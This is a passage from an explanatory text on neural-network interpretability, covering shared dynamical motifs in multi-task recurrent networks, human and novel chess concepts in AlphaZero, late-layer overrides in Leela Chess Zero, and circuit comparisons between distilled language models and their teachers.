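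With c = 0, the network has fixed points at 0, 5 and 10, where the activation does not change. The ones at 0 and 10 are stable, because the activation returns to them after a small change. The one at 5 is unstable. An activation of 6 moves to 6.2 and keeps rising to 10, while an activation of 4 moves to 3.8 and keeps falling to 0. The unit can therefore store which side of 5 it started on.

With c = 2, the unstable point moves from 5 to 3. A unit that starts at 4 now ends at 10 instead of 0, so the rule input has reversed the answer without changing any weight. With c = 6, only the fixed point at 10 remains, so the unit can't store any information. This second change is a bifurcation, which means that fixed points appear, vanish or change their stability.

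In a network with 256 units, each fixed point is a list of 256 activations, which researchers find by numerical search while holding the input constant. Directions vary continuously, so remembering one takes more than two stable points. The network uses an approximate ring attractor, which is a ring of fixed points. Activations pushed off the ring return to it but don't drift along it, so their position on the ring stores the direction.

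Driscoll and colleagues use the term dynamical motif for a set of fixed points and the surrounding dynamics that together do one job, such as storing a direction. They first worked out the motifs in a network trained only on MemoryPro:

1. Before the stimulus, the activations settle at a fixed point in the centre of the ring.
2. The stimulus pulls them towards a different fixed point for each direction. The output weights don't pick up this movement, so the network doesn't respond too early.
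3. When the stimulus disappears, the activations settle on the ring and stay there.
4. When the fixation signal drops to zero, the ring rotates to where the output weights can read it, and the network responds.

This is a mechanism in the full sense, and a much more complete one than anybody has for BERT's grammar.

### Evidence that tasks share motifs

To test whether two tasks use the same motif, Driscoll and colleagues mixed the tasks' rule inputs in varying proportions, from all of one to all of the other in steps of 5%, and searched for fixed points at each step. They counted a motif as shared if its fixed point moved smoothly and its stability didn't change. In the one-unit network, the unstable point moves smoothly from 5 to 3 as c rises from 0 to 2, but it disappears before c reaches 6.

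MemoryPro and MemoryAnti passed this test in a network trained on both. While the stimulus is on, the rule input shifts an unstable fixed point, which sends the activations towards a different stable point in each task, much as in the one-unit example. After that, both tasks use the same ring to store the direction of the coming response, so the network has already done the "anti" step before the memory period begins.

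Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs, which surprised the researchers. A shortage of units therefore does not seem to be the only reason for sharing. The researchers suspect it arises because the tasks are built from common subtasks, though the training method may also contribute.

For the full set of 15 tasks, Driscoll and colleagues used task variance to decide what to examine. Task variance measures how much a unit's activation varies as the stimulus changes. The 2019 experiment had computed it for each unit and task, but Driscoll and colleagues computed it separately for each period of a task, such as stimulus, memory and response. Training penalised activity, so a unit that varies a lot is probably doing something useful. When they sorted units and task periods by similarity, clear blocks appeared, such as one group of units for remembering directions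 and another for remembering categories. The blocks were similar across 48 combinations of design choices. Untrained networks resembled trained ones much less, so the inputs alone don't explain the blocks.

Interpolation then confirmed some of these groupings. Two tasks that require judging whether a pair of stimuli belong to the same or opposite categories shared two stable points, which stored the first stimulus's category but not its exact direction. DelayAnti and ReactPro, a task that requires an immediate response, had little overlap in their activity, and interpolating between them made the relevant fixed point jump.

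To test what each cluster causes, the researchers lesioned clusters by setting all their units to zero for a whole trial. Removing the cluster for delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response, because the ring of fixed points no longer rotated to where the output weights could read it. The dynamics during the stimulus hardly changed. Removing the "anti" cluster disrupted MemoryAnti but left MemoryPro's fixed points almost intact. Zero is a safer replacement value here than in most networks because training pushes idle softplus units towards zero.

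These analyses required some judgement. The number of clusters depends on a cut-off that Driscoll and colleagues call arbitrary, and they combined neighbouring clusters for two of the six lesions they show. Several hundred fixed points can move at once during interpolation, so the researchers usually followed the one nearest to where the activations ended up. For the category tasks, they followed the nearest unstable point instead because it seemed more relevant. The choice didn't matter there, since the tasks also shared the nearest fixed point, but it might matter for a less clear pair of tasks.

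### Learning a new task with one new vector

If the network's motifs are reusable parts, a new task that needs only existing parts should be quick to learn. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, then froze all the weights except the new rule's input vector and trained that. The vector has 256 of the roughly 72,000 weights in a network with 256 units. The networks learned the task. The researchers then varied what the networks had learned beforehand, using five networks for each condition.

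| Earlier training | Relevant motifs available | Learning MemoryAnti |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Anti and memory | Fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | Anti and memory | About as fast |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | Memory only | Slow and variable |
| None | Neither | Slow or unsuccessful |

In the second row, which is the most informative, two well-chosen tasks worked about as well as fourteen, so the benefit came from particular motifs rather than the amount of earlier training. Driscoll and colleagues chose those two tasks based on what they knew about the mechanism, so this is one of the few cases where somebody used an explanation of a hidden layer to decide how to train a network.

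In the networks that learned fast, activity during the stimulus closely overlapped with activity in DelayAnti, and later activity overlapped with MemoryPro. Interpolation found shared fixed points in both periods. The networks that had never learned an "anti" task had to produce a new fixed point for it using the input vector alone, although they still reused the old memory ring. The researchers identified what the new vector reused, whereas Morris and colleagues could only suggest that their 13 trainable numbers drew on knowledge already in the language model.

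The result held fairly well for other tasks. When Driscoll and colleagues held out each task in turn, earlier training helped at first with nearly all of them. On two tasks that require comparing a pair of directions, networks with earlier training never performed as well as a network trained in full, and both tasks have a period unlike anything in the other tasks. ReactAnti also has such a period, yet networks learned it easily either way, so a missing motif doesn't always matter. The researchers measured how unusual a task was in networks that had already learned it, so an engineer facing a truly new task wouldn't have that measurement.

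Later work has found a similar pattern in other networks. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice between goods. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping directions in the hidden layer. The fifth, which requires memory because it shows the options one after another, used nearly separate directions. In *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), networks learned to reproduce a series of mathematical systems. Connections that carried over earlier learning clearly helped when the systems were versions of the same equations, but made little difference when the systems were unrelated. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) describes a model designed around this pattern, with separate modules that each perform one reusable computation.

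Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, repeated the experiment's design on related tasks, with 72 networks per condition, to test measures of similarity between networks. They took the earlier finding as the right answer, so their results aren't quite independent confirmation of the motifs. They expected that the more of the subtasks a network had learned beforehand, the more its dynamics would resemble those of a network trained freely on the combined task. Only a measure that accounts for how activity changes over time recovered this order; two popular measures that compare only the shape of the activity did not. This gives reason for caution, at least with recurrent networks, about the similarity scores that researchers often use to judge whether a network has kept its old features.

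### Separate tasks without separate units

The clusters are easy to find partly because softplus units can't be negative. The 2019 experiment found few clusters in networks with tanh units, which are also common and have activations from −1 to 1. Driscoll and colleagues argued that the clusters still exist but don't line up with individual units. The units u = x1 + x2 and v = x1 − x2 in the first section are a small example. Neither is specialised, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees recovers x1 and x2, apart from their scale.

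Saha, Bergen and Khosla tested this in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (October 2026). They trained softplus and tanh networks on 11 of the tasks, all to above 95% accuracy, and chose two that have nothing in common: Anti, which requires a response opposite to the stimulus, and DM1, which requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They then looked for two parts of the hidden layer, one for each task, where removing either part harms only its own task.

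A part could be a set of units, a set of directions after a rotation, or a set of directions after a linear map that can also stretch and skew the space. They scored each split by subtracting the larger unintended drop in accuracy from the smaller intended drop, counting negative results as zero. If removing part A lowers task A by 60 points and task B by 10, and removing part B lowers task B by 50 and task A by 5, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

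| How the hidden layer is split | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The two tasks are partly separable in the tanh network, but someone who examined it one unit at a time would conclude that they are inseparable. The scores are for only one pair of tasks, chosen because they share no computation. For two pairs that do share a computation, no linear map scored above about 0.05 in either kind of network. We would expect this if those tasks use the same mechanism, and it suggests that the method doesn't find separations that aren't there.

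A flexible enough map might still produce a separation by chance, so Saha and colleagues ran further controls on ten tanh networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a context signal. Fitted linear maps scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps fitted to shuffled answers. Rotations scored near zero here, so the two judgements depend on directions that aren't at right angles.

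These networks also contain information that can be decoded but is apparently not needed. The single direction that best predicts the strength of the motion accounts for 77% of its variation, yet removing that direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. But removing a 15-dimensional part for motion cut accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%. Elazar and colleagues avoided this problem in BERT by removing many directions instead of one.

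### Addition, subtraction and multiplication

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, November 2026) found that a network can have the right mechanism and still adapt slowly, whereas in the results described so far, fast learning has accompanied the right motifs.

The researchers trained small non-recurrent networks, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, on arithmetic that wraps around at 31 as a clock does at 12, so that 20 + 15 = 4. Earlier research had shown how such networks add. The network turns each number into angles on a circle, at a few different frequencies, and adds the angles. Subtraction can use the same angles, combined differently, but multiplication needs another representation.

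Ordinary training leaves about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer nearly unused. Sager and colleagues also trained networks with a modified rule that gives every neuron a learning signal of equal size. These networks do addition the same way but use almost all the neurons. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights on a new operation and counted the passes through the training data needed to reach 90% accuracy on new examples.

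| New operation | No earlier training | After addition, ordinary network | After addition, spread-out network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 1,410 | 640 | 1,540 |
| Multiplication | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1,940 |

Learning addition first cut the time to learn subtraction by more than half but increased the time to learn multiplication by half, which fits the idea that reuse helps only if the new task needs the same parts. But the spread-out network has those parts too, and it learned subtraction no faster than a new network. The idle neurons account for about two-thirds of the ordinary network's advantage. In a further set of runs, removing them raised its time from 652 to 1,204, compared with 1,480 for the spread-out network.

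Idle neurons seem to matter only when a task requires new hidden features. On tasks such as (a + b + 7), where a network can keep its features and change only how it reads them, both kinds of network learned 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than from scratch, and neither had a consistent advantage.

Fast fine-tuning is therefore weaker evidence of a reused mechanism than it looks, because the network may have used idle units to learn a new one. The MemoryAnti experiment is more convincing. The researchers froze the recurrent weights so that training couldn't rewire idle units, and they checked the fixed points afterwards.

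### Whether this works in larger networks

Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that interpolation can show that two tasks share a motif but can't rule it out. If the fixed points jump along one path between two rule inputs, they might still move smoothly along another, and nobody can check every path. Tasks may also have similar dynamics without sharing an exact fixed point.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. All 15 combine a few subtasks, so they are unusually well suited to reusable parts. Their inputs stay constant within each period apart from noise, and a fixed point is defined only for a constant input. None of the tasks required precise timing, for which networks often use repeating cycles of activity. Driscoll and colleagues expect fixed points to be a poor description of tasks with complex patterns or continuously changing inputs. Language is an example, because a language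 model receives a new token at every step.

Another obstacle is that establishing reuse takes a lot of work. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026), which studies a network trained on the same family of 15 tasks, points out that each task and each period needs its own detailed analysis. The paper offers a quicker diagnostic that locates where the dynamics change, but confirming a shared motif would still require going through the tasks one by one. This is feasible for 15 tasks and a few hundred units, but hard to imagine for a model with billions of weights and no list of its tasks.

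Other network designs may not work this way. Guilhot and colleagues applied their measure to small versions of Mamba, a newer design for processing sequences. The results suggest that these models may learn simple tasks without changing their recurrent dynamics, in which case there may be no new motifs to find.

There is some evidence that brains, which are much larger than any of these networks, also reuse patterns of activity across tasks. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, recorded from monkeys that switched between three related tasks and found that the same directions of neural activity carried the relevant information in each. But recordings don't include the equations that produce the activity. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, warn that a model can reproduce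 recorded activity almost perfectly and still have the wrong dynamics. Artificial networks don't have this problem, because every weight is available and the equations are therefore known.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect orderly representations in larger multi-task networks. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, consider a network that makes several yes-or-no judgements about a few hidden quantities from noisy observations. Suppose the quantities are x1 and x2, and the two tasks are to judge whether x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are above zero. If the network is rightly more confident when these values are further from zero, it must have information about how large each one is. Together, the two values determine x1 and x2. For example, if x1 + x2 is 0.2 and x1 − x2 is 0.4, then x1 is 0.3 and x2 is −0.1.

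Vafidis and colleagues proved that a network whose confidence is always correct must encode the best estimate of all the quantities if it has at least as many independent tasks as there are quantities. With standard output functions, a linear probe can read this estimate, at least approximately. The noise is necessary because without it the network could be certain of every answer, and its confidence would not depend on distance from a task's boundary. They confirmed the prediction in recurrent networks and GPT-2-style transformers. The theorem assumes ideal performance and tasks with straight boundaries. It covers only what can be decoded from the network and doesn't identify a mechanism like the ring attractor in MemoryPro.

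The search for separable directions is easier to apply to large networks than the search for fixed points, and Saha and colleagues tried it on existing image and language models. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, they looked for one set of directions for what a picture contains and another for its artistic style. A picture's nearest neighbours in the style directions shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content directions did. When they were limited to sorting individual units into two groups, the ratio was 1.1. They found a similar division between grammar and meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion weights. In these image and language models, they tested the directions by retrieving similar pictures and sentences, but didn't remove the directions to measure what the model could no longer do. The results therefore establish that the two kinds of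 information can be read separately, but leave open whether the models use them that way.

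## A chess network with two outputs

Researchers had assembled the recurrent network's 15 tasks from a few subtasks, so they knew roughly which parts to look for. They had no such list for chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Its hidden layers could hold ideas that chess players use, ideas that no player has had, or nothing a player would recognise.

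AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied a multi-task network with two heads on one backbone:

- The input describes the current position and the seven before it, as 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers.
- The backbone has 20 blocks of convolutional layers. Each block adds its results to the activations it receives and passes on 16,384 numbers, 256 for each square of the board.
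- The policy head turns the last block's activations into a probability for every possible move.
- The value head turns the same activations into one number between −1 and 1, the expected result of the game.

The search procedure, called Monte Carlo tree search, tries out possible continuations, using the policy output to choose which moves to explore and the value output to rate the positions it reaches. AlphaZero plays its training games with this search. The policy head then learns to match how often the search visited each move, and the value head learns to predict who won. The policy output is therefore a quick estimate of what a longer search would choose.

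### Human concepts in the backbone

McGrath and colleagues took most of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for things like king safety, mobility and threats. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops. They trained linear probes for each concept at every block of the network and at many points in a training run of one million steps. Each probe was trained on up to 100,000 positions from human games. As controls, they probed the raw input and an untrained network, and trained probes on random targets.

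Most concepts were hard to decode until about step 32,000. After that, their probe scores rose quickly from block to block and levelled off by about block 10. From step 64,000 onwards, a probe on block 10 could predict more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. The scores rise over several blocks partly because a convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares, so the network needs several convolutions to work out how far a bishop can move along a diagonal.

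There were exceptions. Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move kept improving through the whole backbone, which suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead. Stockfish's measure of threats was easiest to decode in an early block and then faded. Later blocks may have used this information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, were hard to decode anywhere.

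The probes' largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score included 12 positions where they rated White too highly. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search follows an exchange of pieces further than usual. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network probably has to anticipate the outcome.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value output from a weighted sum of human concepts. By step 128,000, the weights for the pieces were close to the values taught to beginners. Material (the pieces each side has left) mattered early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about step 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, reached a similar view from games between saved copies of the network, before he had seen the other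 results. The copy from step 16,000, which Kramnik thought valued material only crudely, lost all 100 games against the copy from step 32,000, according to the 2022 journal version.

This agreement makes it more likely that the concepts describe something real about how the network plays. But a weighted sum that imitates the value output does not show how the value head computes it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure only correlation. They considered altering the activations to test whether the network uses the concepts, but warned that this could put the network into states that never occur in play.

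The later blocks are the least well explained. Since probe scores level off around block 10, these blocks must be selecting moves or computing things outside the list of concepts. The researchers also used a method that needs no such list, splitting each block's activations into 36 recurring patterns. Some patterns in the early blocks clearly marked possible moves, but most patterns in the later blocks remained unexplained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in a chess transformer with 270 million weights. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be decoded with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones.

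Knowing which concepts a network contains also isn't enough to predict which moves it will choose. When McGrath and colleagues repeated the training, the concepts developed in much the same way. Yet in the Ruy Lopez opening, the probability of one standard reply for Black was 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7% in four training runs. Many experts consider this reply and its main rival equally good, so the choice hardly matters, but nobody could have predicted it from the probes.

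### Searching for concepts that players lack

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, wanted to find chess concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have, and published the final results in the journal PNAS in 2025. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in a hidden layer, as a linear probe does, but used AlphaZero's own choices in place of human labels:

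1. Take positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the network, close in strength, disagree about the best move.
2. Run the search on each position, and record the continuation that AlphaZero chooses and some inferior ones.
3. Find a vector v such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ after every move, where z⁺ holds the activations in the chosen continuation and z⁻ those in an inferior one. Keep v sparse, with as few non-zero numbers as possible.

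Suppose a layer has three activations. After one move they are (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) in the inferior one, and after two moves they are (3, 6, 2) and (4, 2, 2). The vector (0, 1, 0) gives 5 for the chosen line against 3 for the inferior one after the first move, and 6 against 2 after the second, so it qualifies. The vector (1, 0, 0) fails at the second move, where it gives 3 against 4. Schut and colleagues also reverse the inequality to find concepts that the chosen line avoids, such as losing a piece.

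With thousands of activations per layer, many vectors will fit any one position, and most will mean nothing in other positions. The researchers therefore filtered the candidates for teachability, checking whether a weaker student network could learn from them. For each vector, they collected other positions in which it also separated AlphaZero's chosen line from an inferior one. The student was the latest earlier copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the final network's top move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They distilled the final network into the student by training it to reproduce the final network's move probabilities on a small set of these positions, then tested it on the rest. In the cases they show, students learned more from a concept's positions than from randomly chosen ones. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

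To filter for novelty, the researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better than an equal number of human ones, no matter how many were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of 1,000 vectors, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

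The novelty filter is the less convincing of the two. It compares games, so it may pass an idea that players know well but rarely get to use. Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts often combine familiar strategies, but argue that the combination is new. The evidence that the network uses such directions is better, because the 2023 version reports that amplifying a concept vector changes AlphaZero's moves.

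### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

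| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, to g5, where a black pawn drives it back to e3. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king's position, and four moves later White can safely give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

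Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, which is about right. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Their reported standard error of 0.12 is too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would still be up to 2.7 standard errors above zero, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

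It is much less clear what the grandmasters learned. The test with people had no comparison group, unlike the test with student networks, which included one trained on random positions. Studying a dozen of AlphaZero's stranger moves might teach a strong player to look for strange moves in general, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think it less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas. Their guess is reasonable, but a second group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have tested it. The results also can't show which concepts are easier to learn, since each player got different concepts and only about four new puzzles for each concept.

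Still, some of the world's best players probably got something useful from a hidden layer without an explanation of it. Schut and colleagues say it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. In terms of the four grades, the players could act on the information although nobody knew the mechanism.

Others have had less success with different tools. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, applied a form of sparse autoencoder to an open-source relative of AlphaZero. Some dictionary items seemed to relate to threats or piece safety, but these examples were hand-picked. When a probe used the items to pick out positions from the better continuations, only about 58% of its picks were right.

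### Right answers that the last layer overrides

Leela Chess Zero is trained in the same way as AlphaZero and is now the strongest neural chess engine. One of its newer networks is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square as a token and, like AlphaZero's network, feeds a policy head and a value head. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that this network looks ahead. In puzzles that it solved, the activations for the square its side would move to on its following turn had an unusually large effect on the choice of the current move.

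In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) asked whether the network always plays the move that its look-ahead supports. They used a version of the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped at a given layer. They switched off the higher layers' contributions and passed the activations straight to the policy head. Playing strength rose with depth, from a rating of 351 for the input to 1,670 for the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network, so the intermediate outputs are meaningful.

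Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that met the same criteria. They included only positions where the network gave each later correct move a probability above 50% after the first had been played for it. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. Most of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead.

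In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move that the policy head ranked first. The value head has the easier task, because it receives the board with the move already made. But the heads share a backbone, so the network can recognise the better position when it is given that position as input.

Look-ahead is clearly present in these puzzles and still affects the output, which counts against the explanation that it fails and the middle layers find the move by luck. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the 2024 tests and found the same pattern. For instance, one attention head carries information from the landing square of the player's second move back to that of the first. In one forgotten checkmate, removing that connection cut the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes could identify the player's second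 move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The researchers say look-ahead operates normally, which is a little strong given the lower probe accuracy, though probes on an untrained network also did worse on these puzzles.

The correct move loses its top rank near the end of the network. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, it still ranks first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward layer can have displaced it. The researchers used Stockfish's formulas to measure how each layer's preferred moves would change the position. Earlier layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

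To test whether this caution causes the override, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations at the second-to-last layer in a direction that puts less weight on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Changes in random directions had far less effect. However, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change must do more than uncover answers the network had already found. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the override works, and they ran the causal tests on only one network.

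The training objective doesn't seem to be at fault. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so training would have taught the policy head to choose that move. More likely, such positions are rare, and a habit of safe play that works in ordinary games carries over to them. Removing the last layer would be a bad remedy because that layer adds about 600 rating points.

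Someone who had correctly traced the look-ahead in these 8,648 positions would have predicted that the network would choose the winning move, and been wrong every time. Ablation would confirm that the look-ahead causally affects the output, but other influences can outweigh it. Predicting what a network does therefore requires knowing everything that contributes to the output and how strongly. A wrong answer also doesn't show that a network failed to compute the right one. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar cases in language models, where late layers replaced a correct answer after the prompt had included false examples.

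In practice, Leela rarely relies on its policy output alone. The search tries several moves and evaluates each with the value head. With enough time it finds the forgotten solutions, although the last layer slows this down. Comparing the two outputs could also help a person catch such errors without examining the network's hidden layers. Before relying on this comparison, they would need to know how often the two heads disagree when the policy head is right.

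## Distilled students that match their teacher's answers

Schut and colleagues used distillation to test whether a weaker chess network could learn a concept, but engineers mostly use it to replace a large network with one that needs less compute. Explaining a teacher's hidden layers takes a lot of work, so it would help if the explanation also applied to its students.

### The distillation loss

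A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, and distillation adds a temperature T to it:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a teacher sees a photograph of a cat and its logits for cat, fox and truck are 5, 3 and 0.

| Temperature | Cat | Fox | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.876 | 0.119 | 0.006 |
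| 2 | 0.690 | 0.254 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.528 | 0.320 | 0.151 |

The label "cat" contains no information about the other classes. The teacher's probabilities add that this picture looks more like a fox than a truck, and a higher temperature makes that easier for a student to learn. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, give the usual loss, which uses both the label and the teacher:

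L = (1 − α) · CE(label, student) + α · T² · KL(teacher, student)

CE is the cross-entropy, −ln of the probability that the student gives the correct class at temperature 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k), where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T. The weight α sets how much the teacher counts, and the factor T² makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures.

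A student with logits 5, 0 and 3 has the logits for fox and truck swapped. Its cross-entropy is 0.13, the same as the teacher's, because both give "cat" a probability of 0.876. But at temperature 4 the divergence is 0.127. Multiplying by T² gives 2.03, so the second term penalizes the mistake.

Neither term involves a hidden layer. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* that the classical method ignores much of the information in the teacher's internal computations, and that later variants add a term comparing chosen hidden layers.

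### One task traced in a teacher and its student

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares the internals of GPT-2, a 2019 language model (12 layers, 124 million weights), with those of its student DistilGPT2 (6 layers, 82 million weights). The models had to continue number sequences in short phrases, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." The researchers measured success by subtracting the logit of the last number given from the logit of the correct next number. This difference averaged 6.1 for the teacher and 3.8 for the student. A difference of 6.1 makes the correct number about 450 times as likely as the last number given, while a difference of 3.8 makes it about 43 times as likely.

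They looked for each network's circuit, the set of components that does the task, by ablation:

1. Record the average activation of every attention head and every MLP (the feed-forward block in each layer) on corrupted sequences.
2. Put this average in place of a component's real activation, working through the layers from last to first and then from first to last.
3. Keep the component if this lowers the logit difference by at least 20%.
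4. Test the connections between the remaining components in the same way.

Ablating everything outside each model's circuit reduced the logit difference by 19% in the teacher and 20% in the student. Ablating only the circuit reduced it to below zero in both. The circuits are therefore necessary for the task and nearly sufficient.

Both networks work in broadly the same way. One head detects the numbers, a later one moves information about them to the final position, and a third helps compute the successor. Haskins and Adams identified these roles from the heads' attention patterns, then checked them with activation patching and probes. The table shows how much the logit difference changed when they ablated the heads for each role.

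| Role of the attention heads | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting repeated items | −27.83% | No counterpart |
| Detecting numbers | −33.18% | −87.73% |
| Moving numbers to the final position | −41.64% | −72.83% |
| Finding the successor | −34.94% | −77.57% |

The student had also merged two of the teacher's MLPs, which compute the next number, into one. Another of the teacher's MLPs pushes it towards repeating the last number, and the student had no counterpart to it. This was an improvement, since ablating that MLP in the teacher slightly raised the teacher's score.

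The percentages somewhat exaggerate the student's fragility, because each is relative to the network's own score and the student starts lower. Ablating the number-detecting heads lowers the student's score by about 3.3 logits and the teacher's by 2.0. For the heads that move numbers, the drops are nearly equal, at 2.7 and 2.5. The student still depends more on each role, and Haskins and Adams suggest that it lacks the teacher's backup heads. But the study doesn't include a small network trained in the ordinary way, so we can't tell whether distillation causes this dependence or whether any network of that size would have it.

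### Scoring how closely a student follows its teacher

Tracing circuits by hand is too slow for large models, so Haskins and Adams also propose an automatic alignment score. It first gives each component an influence I, the drop in performance from ablating it divided by the largest such drop in the same network. It then matches each teacher component with the most similar component of the student, and averages over all the pairs:

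A = average of S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

S is the similarity of the two components' activations. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 1 and 0.6 contributes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A pair with the same similarity and no influence in either network contributes 0.9.

This example shows a weakness of the score, which counts all of GPT-2's 144 heads and 12 MLPs equally even though most of them hardly matter for continuing a number sequence. Dividing by each network's own largest drop also hides the student's greater reliance on single heads. These two effects may be why GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 score 0.945 despite the differences between their circuits.

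The researchers calculated the score for two more pairs, BERT with its student DistilBERT and Llama-3.1-8B with its student Minitron, which has 4 billion weights. The output gap in the table is the distance between the teacher's and student's average logit differences.

| Networks | Task | Output gap | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Minitron | Numerals | 0.69 | 0.978 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | Numerals | 2.20 | 0.945 |
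| BERT and DistilBERT | Numerals | 0.88 | 0.887 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | Number words | 5.53 | 0.940 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | Number words | 0.66 | 0.841 |
| GPT-2 and DistilBERT (not teacher and student) | Numerals | 6.29 | 0.765 |

BERT and DistilBERT have more similar outputs than GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 do, but their internals are less aligned. Haskins and Adams conclude that similar performance does not reliably indicate similar computation. That conclusion is right, but this comparison supports it only weakly. On number words, BERT and DistilBERT have similar outputs partly because both fail, scoring the wrong word higher on average. The traced circuits are better evidence, because GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 both solve the numeral task but split the computation differently.

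Llama and Minitron have the highest alignment, but engineers made Minitron by removing layers from Llama and then distilling the original Llama into the remaining layers. Much of the similarity probably comes from the weights Minitron inherited.

All these tasks need only a short answer. Haskins and Adams present the specific circuits as case studies, and expect only the general tendencies to merge parts, drop parts and rely more heavily on fewer of them to carry over to other models. Even similar parts don't guarantee similar ability. In a sentence where John gives Mary some milk, GPT-2 can work out that Mary receives it. DistilGPT2 has heads resembling the ones GPT-2 uses for this, but can't do the task reliably.

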